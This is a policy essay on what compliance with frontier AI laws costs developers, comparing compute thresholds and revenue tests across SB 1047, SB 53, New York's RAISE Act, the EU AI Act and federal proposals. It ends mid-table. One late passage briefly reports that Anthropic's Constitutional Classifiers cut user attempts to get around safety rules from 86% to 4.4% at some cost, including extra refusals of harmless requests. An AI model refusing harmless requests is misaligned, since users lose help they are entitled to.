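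At the highest hourly rate and number of hours, the first year of compliance costs about 1% of the cheapest training run that met the act's main test. The share would reach 5% only if each of the 2,810 hours cost almost $1,800. New York has since rewritten the act, so these figures are at best a rough guide to what compliance will cost developers in 2027.

Rinehart argues more broadly that official estimates of compliance cost tend to be too low. He bases this on a test he published for AEI in March 2025, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as compliance officers at companies subject to three other rules. Two are California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions. The third is a federal proposal from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the bureau every quarter.

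| Rule | Official estimate, first-year hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". Claude and Grok did, although Grok's figure for the federal rule is only 14% above the official one (own arithmetic). ChatGPT's first-year estimates are partly or wholly below the official figures for all three rules. The evidence for Rinehart's conclusion is stronger for later years. California expected companies to spend 18 to 36 hours a year on risk assessments after the first year, while the chatbots' estimates ranged from 40 to 240 hours.

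A more basic problem is that the test compares two sets of guesses, and nobody measured how many hours any company spent. Unless there is some reason to trust the chatbot more, its higher number is not evidence that the official estimates are too low.

The federal rule is the closest of the three to the laws on frontier models, but its official estimate doesn't give a firm figure per company. The Bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected between zero and 15 of them. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. With five companies, the same total gives 1,000 hours each (own arithmetic), which is close to Claude's estimate. Much of the gap between Rinehart's figure and Claude's may therefore come from the number of companies rather than how long the work takes.

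Other evidence on official estimates is mixed. Three trade groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found that agencies lacked rigorous methods for estimating paperwork. One estimate in that review was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. The review is good evidence that official estimates are unreliable, but it doesn't show that they are usually too low.

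In his piece on New York, Rinehart treats the wide spread of the chatbots' answers as a sign of how unpredictable the RAISE Act could be, but it could equally mean that chatbots are bad at this task. He acknowledges that the method is weak and called his March estimates "heroic".

Even if his claim were true, the conclusion would still hold for developers near the American threshold. If the real first-year cost were three times the highest estimate at $200 an hour, it would be about $1.7 million, or 1.7% of the cost of a $100 million run (own arithmetic). The highest dollar estimate he quotes for the federal reporting rule comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who expected companies to pay up to $815,500 a year, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a run.

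### Who exceeds the European threshold

Underestimating compliance costs matters more in Europe, where a training run at the threshold costs about a tenth as much. Enough time has passed to check Clark's prediction that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected, and his guess about Mistral.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice was written on the assumption that "only about 5-15 providers" would owe the duties for models with systemic risk, according to a statement by its drafters in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) estimated that 11 providers worldwide had models trained with more than 10^25 operations. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers (own count), and 19 of them were made by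 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

By mid-2025, the number of companies was still within the range the drafters had assumed, so Clark's prediction had not come true in that respect. The number of models had grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, in March 2023, as the first model at this scale. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. These counts are now well over a year old, and the true numbers are very likely higher.

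Clark was probably right about Mistral. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train, a low-precision figure based on the model's reported training cost and a cloud company's prices. That is only 10% above the threshold, so the true figure could easily be below it, but the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2 leaves more room for error.

Two other developers on the list, the American startup Inflection and Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, are much smaller than Google or Meta. Inflection's models may not exceed the AI Act's threshold. The Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 operations, and Inflection reported exactly that number for Inflection-2. For Inflection-2.5 it reported 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 operations on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The Act's duties also depend on whether a company offers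 the model in the EU, so being on the list does not prove that the Act covers a company.

The next table shows what an illustrative compliance cost of $1 million would mean for these developers, with Grok-3 for comparison. The run costs are based on Clark's 2024 price per operation (own arithmetic).

| Developer and model | Estimated training compute | Cost of the run | Compliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
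| Inflection, Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $10.4 million | 9.6% |
| Mistral, Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11.4 million | 8.7% |
| Zhipu, GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $12.5 million | 8.0% |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $21.8 million | 4.6% |
| Zhipu, GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | $37.4 million | 2.7% |
| xAI, Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $478 million | 0.2% |

Clark's price may be too low for some of these companies. The European Commission says that training a model at the threshold costs "tens of millions of Euros", and a €1 million compliance cost would be 3.3% of a €30 million training cost. Even so, the critics' case is strongest here, because a European company with far less money than Google owes the same kind of duties, and a plausible compliance bill is a noticeable share of its training cost.

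The number of small companies in this position is easy to exaggerate. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code of Practice, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Some are small, such as Pleias and Aleph Alpha. But the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company without a systemic-risk model may choose to sign the safety chapter, so a signature is not evidence that a company has a model above 10^25 FLOP. The legal requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to more than 30 companies in August 2026 are not evidence of this either. They concerned copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and these duties also apply to general-purpose models far below the threshold.

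In its preliminary guidelines, the AI Office also promised special consideration, including on deadlines, for companies bringing their first systemic-risk model to the European market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports that an official later said some smaller providers had been forthcoming with information while larger ones hesitated. This weakly suggests that size has not been the main obstacle, though willingness to share information is little evidence of what compliance costs.

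As of mid-2025, no comparable company appeared above the American threshold. Epoch AI gave estimates above 10^26 only for Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Mistral Large 2 used about a fifth of the threshold amount. Epoch AI expects the number of models above 10^26 to grow quickly.

### Legal uncertainty and liability

Many critics of SB 1047 worried less about the cost of writing documents than about the consequences if those documents turned out to be wrong. A fine or an order to delete a model is harder for a developer to budget for than a safety protocol when the law does not define what level of safety is sufficient.

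How much this matters depends on the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the developer's estimate of its chance of having to pay. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act set fines at 5% of compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, or $5 million and $15 million on Rinehart's figures. If paperwork costs $200 an hour, the expected fine for a first violation exceeds the first year's paperwork cost once the chance of paying is above about 4% for the lowest estimate of hours, or 11% for the highest (own arithmetic). The critics' claim is therefore plausible even if fines are fairly unlikely.

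Supporters' main argument also fails for fines set as a percentage of compute cost, because these do not become a smaller share of the budget as training runs grow. Under SB 1047's maximum of 10% for a first violation, a developer with a 5% chance of paying that maximum would have had an expected fine of 0.5% of its training cost, whether the run cost $100 million or $10 billion (own arithmetic).

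The dispute is largely about q and whether a careful developer can reduce it. Andreessen Horowitz argued that a developer could not do so with any confidence under SB 1047. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and said only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers and auditors had no standard AI safety tests to check a model against. Company officers would have had to sign risk assessments under penalty of perjury, and a court could have ordered a full shutdown of the model, which would also have hurt any startup that had built products on it.

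In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Jess Miers, a lawyer at the technology industry group, objected that developers would have to invest heavily in compliance and monitoring long before they knew whether their product was viable. This is a disadvantage for newcomers, since an established company can spread the cost of the same systems over products that already earn money.

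Some of the legal fears look overstated. Andreessen Horowitz concedes in its letter that perjury under California law requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts, so an honest misjudgement of risk would not normally be perjury. The firm also argues that the bill created new liability because contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule would do little to protect a developer whose model had contributed to mass deaths, because most victims would have no contract with the developer and their losses would not be purely economic.

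There is some evidence that legal risk changes what companies do. The firm pointed out that in the summer of 2024 Apple and Meta both said they would hold back AI products from the EU because of its regulations. Both companies could afford to comply, which fits the view that uncertainty can matter more than cost. But the article the firm cites on Apple was about the EU's competition law for large technology companies, and both announcements came a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The announcements show how companies react to European regulation in general, but they are weak evidence about compute thresholds.

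A company just below either of the AI Act's compute thresholds still cannot be sure that it will stay outside the rules. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, but in early 2026 it gave low priority to a measure setting out the criteria for doing so, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission is also free to depart from the lower threshold that it uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

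Enforcement in Europe has so far been gradual. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or require it to withdraw a model. However, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its first formal step, late that month, was to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that these requests were less simple than their title suggested, and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional ones. He is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Answering the requests takes time and legal advice, costs that an estimate of paperwork hours could easily leave out.

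In California the risk from fines is now much smaller than it would have been under SB 1047. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation exceeds $214,000, the lowest RAISE Act estimate, only if the developer puts its chance of paying the maximum above 21% (own arithmetic, using that estimate as a stand-in for the cost of California's paperwork). The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the smaller developers for whom Andreessen Horowitz spoke would not face them.

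## The view that the company should be measured, not the model

California's law measures the company as well as the model, so it spares smaller developers from fines. Some writers would measure only the company, mainly for reasons related to risk. Their proposal also matters for the argument about compliance cost, because a company's revenue or research budget is better evidence of what it can afford than the cost of one training run.

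### Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. It was written by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. They propose regulating a company based on a property of the company itself, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The duties would then concern the company's conduct as a whole.

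Supporters of this view accept that the law often relies on proxies, but they object to training compute because it has become a worse proxy for what a model can do. In September 2024, the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It performs better when it uses more computation to answer, and that computation doesn't count as training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

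Another problem is that there is no agreed way to count training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count part of a run twice after a restart, and what would happen if models kept learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, and so disagree about whether it covers a given model. Developers would have a reason to choose the method that keeps them below the threshold, which would give regulators a reason to inspect their records. Those inspections would add to compliance costs, presumably for companies just under the threshold too. The Future Society's estimate doesn't include the cost of inspections.

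Companies change more slowly than models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators can keep track of companies more easily. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, partly because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one product at a time because a drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory.

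Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could also choose to count only compute spending. If the figure is high enough, they write, the test "will obviously avoid covering smaller companies".

The definition of research is the weak point. The clause counts activity with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that trains models at night and serves customers during the day would have to decide how much of a computing cluster to count, which is no easier than answering the questions about compute. This difficulty matters less only if few companies spend close to $1 billion. That was plausible in 2025, when Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated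 that five to ten American firms were at the frontier.

### What a company test implies for cost

A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of $500 million in revenue and 0.5% of $1 billion in research spending. The table adds two other hypothetical costs and compares them with Clark's $104 million training run, assuming the developer does one such run a year (own arithmetic).

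| Yearly compliance cost | Share of a $104 million run | Share of $100 million in revenue | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $1 billion in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.96% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 4.8% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 19% | 20% | 4% | 2% |

If a law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the fourth column gives the highest share of revenue that any of them would pay. A company with $5 billion in revenue would pay a tenth of that share. The calculation does not use the price of an operation, so cheaper chips do not change this maximum.

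Revenue doesn't show how much money a company can spare for compliance, though. A company can take in $500 million and spend $700 million, in which case investors pay for compliance along with everything else. Research spending likewise shows only that a company had the money, and it may have none left.

A company test also does not determine how much compliance costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the duties should be, but say these could range from publishing some facts about risky activities to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants. Strict oversight could easily cost more than $5 million a year. At $50 million, it would be 5% of a $1 billion research budget (own arithmetic).

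Regulating the company instead of the model might lower the cost of compliance. If nothing in the law depends on whether a model is new, a developer can report on all its models at regular intervals instead of writing a report for each release. Part of the per-model cost then becomes a fixed cost. The company would still have to disclose more when it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

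### The California Report's warning

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, is more sceptical of measuring companies. It sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of the model (including training compute), the model's properties (such as test results) or its impact (such as the number of users).

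The report mainly advises choosing the kind of threshold that fits the purpose of the law. Lawmakers who want to encourage start-ups might exempt companies by headcount or revenue, while those who want to prevent misuse might look at test results. Its other criteria are how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue does fairly well on these criteria. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, and accountants have settled ways of measuring it, although outsiders may not see a private company's books.

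Even so, the report finds generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" at present. Small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. Such a threshold could also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The warning is about customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so it applies more to total revenue than to spending on AI research.

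Like *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the report recommends using a compute threshold as a first filter at most. It also recommends letting lawmakers replace compute with another measure, as well as change the threshold number.

### How the revenue test grew

SB 53 had no revenue test until a hearing on 16 July 2025, when Senator Wiener agreed to the $100 million requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the change by quoting the California Report's criticism of compute thresholds, but did not quote the report's warning about generic company tests.

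The committee cited Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, published nine days before the hearing, for the figure. Anthropic had given two examples of a possible cutoff: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. The amendment used only the first, so the bill would no longer have covered a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

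By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. Others removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill became broader in one respect, because developers below the revenue threshold, who would have owed no reports under the July version, now owed the basic transparency report and incident reports. The committee does not derive its revenue figure from an estimate of compliance cost in either analysis.

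New York's switch from compute cost to the same $500 million figure in March 2026 changed who bears the burden. Consider a developer with $50 million in revenue that spends $150 million on compute for one run above 10^26 operations. The RAISE Act as passed would have imposed all its duties on this company, but the amended act imposes only the lighter ones. The change has the opposite effect on a developer with $600 million in revenue whose only run above 10^26 costs $70 million. The original act would not have covered it, and the amended one imposes the full set of duties. (Both companies are invented.)

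California, New York and Illinois have only partly adopted entity-based regulation. Their laws still use training compute to determine which companies are covered, and then use revenue to determine the extent of each company's obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a mixed design like this could be a sensible intermediate step, but that it would keep some of the drawbacks of compute thresholds.

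### Federal proposals

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination of criteria in its *Advanced AI Framework* (June). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

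The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but there is no lower tier, so a developer that meets neither financial test would have no obligations. Covered developers would have more obligations than under the state laws. They would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, run a security programme with regular penetration tests, and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. The $5 million assumption is less reliable for these obligations than for California's.

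Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft bill and shown it to members of Congress. Politico first reported this on 16 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), gives the same financial tests but attributes them to the framework. It calls the bill an early, private draft, so the figures may change.

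The rival FRONTIER Act uses the 10^26 threshold. Its requirements would also vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, instead describes obligations that depend on what a system can do. Neither account gives a dollar figure for the tiers, so the burden on a mid-sized developer is hard to judge.

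| Proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample clause | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| SB 53, amendments of July 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million in annual revenue |
| SB 53 as enacted, upper tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included |
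| Anthropic, framework of June 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Duties vary by size |

Another federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

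### The companies' own interest

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are helping to write the laws they would have to obey. Each has published a blueprint for federal legislation, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) notes.

A company far above every proposed threshold must comply wherever the threshold is set, so its commercial interest is in which other companies must comply. A low threshold imposes the same fixed cost on smaller rivals, for whom it is a larger share of revenue. A cost of $5 million is 1% of $500 million in revenue but 0.01% of $50 billion (own arithmetic). A large developer that wanted to burden its rivals would therefore ask for a low threshold.

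Anthropic's proposals only partly fit that pattern. The revenue threshold it proposed rose from $100 million in 2025 to $500 million in 2026, which exempts more rivals, and it cited the exemption for smaller companies as one reason for endorsing SB 53. But its compute threshold is lower than the states', and its research test would cover a well-funded newcomer that California places in the lower tier.

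Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED was less sure, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars in capital and a handful of startups could arguably reach that revenue. Companies near a threshold have a more obvious interest in raising it, and opponents of SB 53 did obtain a higher threshold.

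### Objections and replies

A revenue test misses a laboratory funded mainly by investors. One that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and earns $20 million would fall into California's lower tier, although $5 million would be only 0.4% of its research spending (own arithmetic). Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover it, and so would Anthropic's framework if the laboratory trained a model above 10^25 operations. Counting research spending would still miss a laboratory that spends $900 million and earns little. But it would cover fast-growing companies earlier if the law also counted planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. California uses the previous year's revenue, so a company can release a very capable model before the heavier duties apply.

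The opposite complaint is that a revenue test covers conglomerates with small AI units. The state laws mostly avoid this, because a company that is just trying out AI will not train a model with more than 10^26 operations. But suppose a retailer with $50 billion in revenue does train one, in a unit that spends $200 million a year on research and earns $30 million. California counts the whole group's revenue and imposes the full duties. Anthropic's framework counts only AI revenue and AI research, so it exempts the company. A $5 million compliance cost is 2.5% of the unit's research budget but 0.01% of the group's revenue (own arithmetic). The group can afford that, so California's result is defensible, though 2.5% might discourage a parent company that already doubts the project.

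If only AI revenue counted, a company that sells office software with a built-in AI assistant would have to decide how much of each subscription to count, and it could choose a method that keeps the total below $500 million.

Counting the whole group also makes it harder to evade the law by dividing a company into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try splitting their research budgets this way. They argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms.

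The objection that revenue is unrelated to a model's danger is harder to answer. Governor Newsom made a similar point against SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. Raising a revenue threshold lowers the highest share of revenue that any covered company has to spend on compliance, but it also exempts the developers of more frontier models from risk assessments. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to order a definition based on the capabilities these laws are meant to address.

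Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. A law triggered by such properties would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Some risks come from the company rather than from any single model, such as when a developer lets a foreign government steal a powerful training method. These are good reasons to regulate the largest developers, but they don't justify ignoring the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for regulating models well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread to them.

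Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute to train. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, if the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it. He could not have extended the law to those developers himself.

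## Which costs count, and against which budget

Anyone who calls compliance cheap has to compare its cost with a budget, whether a law's threshold is based on the model or the company. Supporters and critics seldom choose the same cost and the same budget for that comparison.

### One compliance bill and four budgets

The Future Society's totals for compliance costs are the most detailed available. At the memo's exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, they are $1.06 million for a model trained with 10^25 operations and $1.53 million for one trained with 10^26. That is about 10% and 1.5% of the rental costs that Clark calculated (own arithmetic). The Future Society's published shares are 0.42% and 0.07%, because it divides the same compliance costs by larger training budgets.

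Research spending is another possible budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers and found that final training runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of each developer's spending on R&D compute. At those shares, a developer with a $104 million final run would spend between $461 million and $1.09 billion on R&D compute in total.

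The table divides the same compliance costs by four budgets, for a developer with one covered model a year (own arithmetic).

| Budget | Size at 10^25 FLOP | Compliance share | Size at 10^26 FLOP | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting compute for the final run | $10.4 million | 10% | $104 million | 1.5% |
| Buying the hardware | $208 million | 0.5% | $2.1 billion | 0.07% |
| All computing for research and development | $46–109 million | 1.0–2.3% | $461 million–$1.09 billion | 0.14–0.33% |
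| Company revenue, at $500 million a year | $500 million | 0.2% | $500 million | 0.3% |

The cost of the final run matters to a developer that already has its staff and research in place and is deciding whether to train one more model. At 10^25 operations, compliance makes that model about 10% more expensive, which could change the decision if the expected profit is small.

The purchase price of the hardware is a better measure of the budget for a new company that has to raise money before it can train anything. Investors who have agreed to put up $2 billion for a cluster are very unlikely to refuse another $1.5 million for compliance. But a company that rents its chips doesn't need the $2 billion, so the hardware price overstates many developers' budgets.

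Comparing compliance cost with the research computing budget shows how much other work compliance displaces. At 10^26 operations, the shares in the table equal between half a day and a little over one day of a year's research computing. That budget excludes researchers' pay, so compliance would be a somewhat smaller share of a full research budget. Revenue is the better comparison for judging whether a company could keep paying every year without new investors, although, as noted above, a company with high revenue may have no money to spare.

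The right budget for comparison depends on what the cost covers. An evaluation that a developer must repeat for each model should be compared with the full cost of developing that model, including the experiments that led to it. Dividing it by the whole company's revenue would make it look too small. A safety framework that covers the whole company should be compared with a year of the company's spending, because it would look too large as a share of one final training run.

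### Why buying and renting differ so much

A middle way between rent and purchase is to charge each model only for the part of the hardware's life that it uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives a simple formula for this:

hardware cost = (training time ÷ replacement time) × number of chips × price per chip

Epoch AI assumed that developers replace their chips after two years. A three-month training run uses an eighth of that time, so an eighth of the hardware's price counts toward the model's cost. With The Future Society's hardware figures, that share is $26 million at 10^25 operations and $262 million at 10^26. Compliance is then 4.1% of the cost at the lower threshold and 0.6% at the higher one (own arithmetic; the three-month run is an assumption).

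At 10^26 operations, a factor of eight in the difference between the two estimates comes from charging a whole cluster to one model. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from different equipment and prices. The Future Society priced A100 chips and the network that connects them, while Clark priced newer H100s at a bulk discount.

The 0.6% figure is probably fairer than either extreme for a developer that owns its chips and keeps them busy. A developer that buys a cluster, trains one model and then fails has paid for the whole cluster, but compliance costs are unlikely to have caused the failure.

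### What real runs cost

Clark's figures describe a hypothetical run exactly at the threshold. Leading developers now spend much more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and multiplying the lowest values gives $130 million (own arithmetic). A $1.5 million compliance bill would be 0.4% of the middle estimate and 1.2% of the lowest.

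That run accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final training in the period, but final training was a small part of its spending on research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $480 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

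The $5 billion is partly a guess. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it counted $2 billion for the research compute. If the period was three years, total research computing would be $6 billion and final runs would be 8% of it instead of 9.6% (own arithmetic). The underlying figures also come from investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter.

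Denain and Wu then repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Both disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The next table compares a $1.5 million bill with three of each company's budgets. It combines Denain and Wu's percentages with revenue figures from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, scaled up to a full year for the two Chinese companies (own arithmetic; the periods overlap but don't match exactly).

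| Developer | Final runs | Research computing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $480 million (0.3%) | $5 billion (0.03%) | $3.7 billion (0.04%) |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $32 million (4.7%) | $141 million (1.1%) | $71 million (2.1%) |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $27 million (5.6%) | $216 million (0.7%) | $54 million (2.8%) |

For OpenAI, the choice between research and revenue hardly matters, because both shares are tiny. For the other two it matters a good deal. Both spent more on research computing than they earned, and Z.ai's total expenses in the first half of 2025 were more than eleven times its revenue. Investors were paying for most of its work and would have been paying for most of its compliance too. (The table does not show that any law covers MiniMax, or that a bill of this size is what either company would face.)

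These estimates have wide error margins. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research computing that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound.

They also wondered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for others. If so, a follower spends less on research per dollar of final training, and its compliance share falls less when compliance cost is divided by all research spending instead of the cost of the final run. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

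The final run can also shrink while the company grows. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation. Epoch AI notes that construction of new data centres continued while the growth of training runs slowed. The same compliance cost would have been a larger share of the cost of the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but this would not mean that OpenAI had become less able to pay.

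More recent company figures are larger. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025. Those numbers come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic brought in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.9 billion of its compute went to training, research and internal use. For either company, a compliance bill of a few million dollars is negligible against any of the four budgets.

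### What a developer may leave out

Even "the cost of the final run" can be defined in more than one way, as can the count of operations. Denain and Wu include both the main pre-training run and the later training that turns the result into a usable product. They count the base model's training once when a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version. A developer making its own estimate could include more or less.

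Suppose a developer spends $85 million on pre-training, $12 million on repeating parts of the run, $9 million on synthetic data and $8 million on later training (all invented figures). The narrowest total is $85 million and the widest is $114 million. Compliance costs of $1.5 million are 1.8% of the first and 1.3% of the second, so the argument about affordability barely changes. But only the wider total exceeds $100 million, so under a cost threshold such as the one in SB 1047, whether the bill covered the model could have depended on which costs were counted.

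The price of each operation depends on similar choices. Large technology companies may pay much less for their own chips than they charge customers, and Epoch AI treats cloud prices as an upper bound because they include the provider's profit. SB 1047 relied on market prices, so a developer with its own chips could not have used a lower internal price.

Most of a developer's incentives favor reporting a low training cost. A low figure might keep the developer below a cost threshold, would have reduced the maximum penalties under SB 1047, and makes any given compliance cost look like a heavier burden. Estimates of that burden based on a developer's own training cost figure therefore deserve some suspicion, unless the developer has also stated what it counted.

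### Costs that grow with the model and its use

The $1.5 million figure leaves out several costs that grow with the size of the model or the number of users. These costs contradict the supporters' premise that compliance costs are mostly fixed.

Tests require the developer to run the model, often many times. If this evaluation compute costs 1% as much as the training run, it adds one percentage point to the compliance ratio however large the run is. That is $1.04 million for Clark's run at 10^26 operations and $10.4 million at 10^27. At 1%, testing costs more than the $1.5 million for everything else once a training run costs more than $150 million (own arithmetic; the 1% is illustrative).

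A test may also cost more per operation than training does. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which involves running the model a lot. The appendix to their article uses 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If evaluation is about as inefficient as reinforcement learning, a test with 1% of the training run's operations would cost roughly 2% to 7% as much as the run (own arithmetic, from the middle of each range).

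Safeguards that run while a model is in use could cost much more. Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop users from getting around a model's safety rules. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early evaluation, the filters reduced the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but with a "meaningful compute cost" and some extra refusals of harmless requests.

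A developer pays that cost every time someone uses the model. Suppose safeguards add 1% to the cost of serving customers. The table compares that 1% with the cost of each company's final training runs (own arithmetic, with the Chinese companies' serving costs scaled up to a year).

| Developer | Serving customers, per year | 1% of that | As a share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $18 million | 3.8% |
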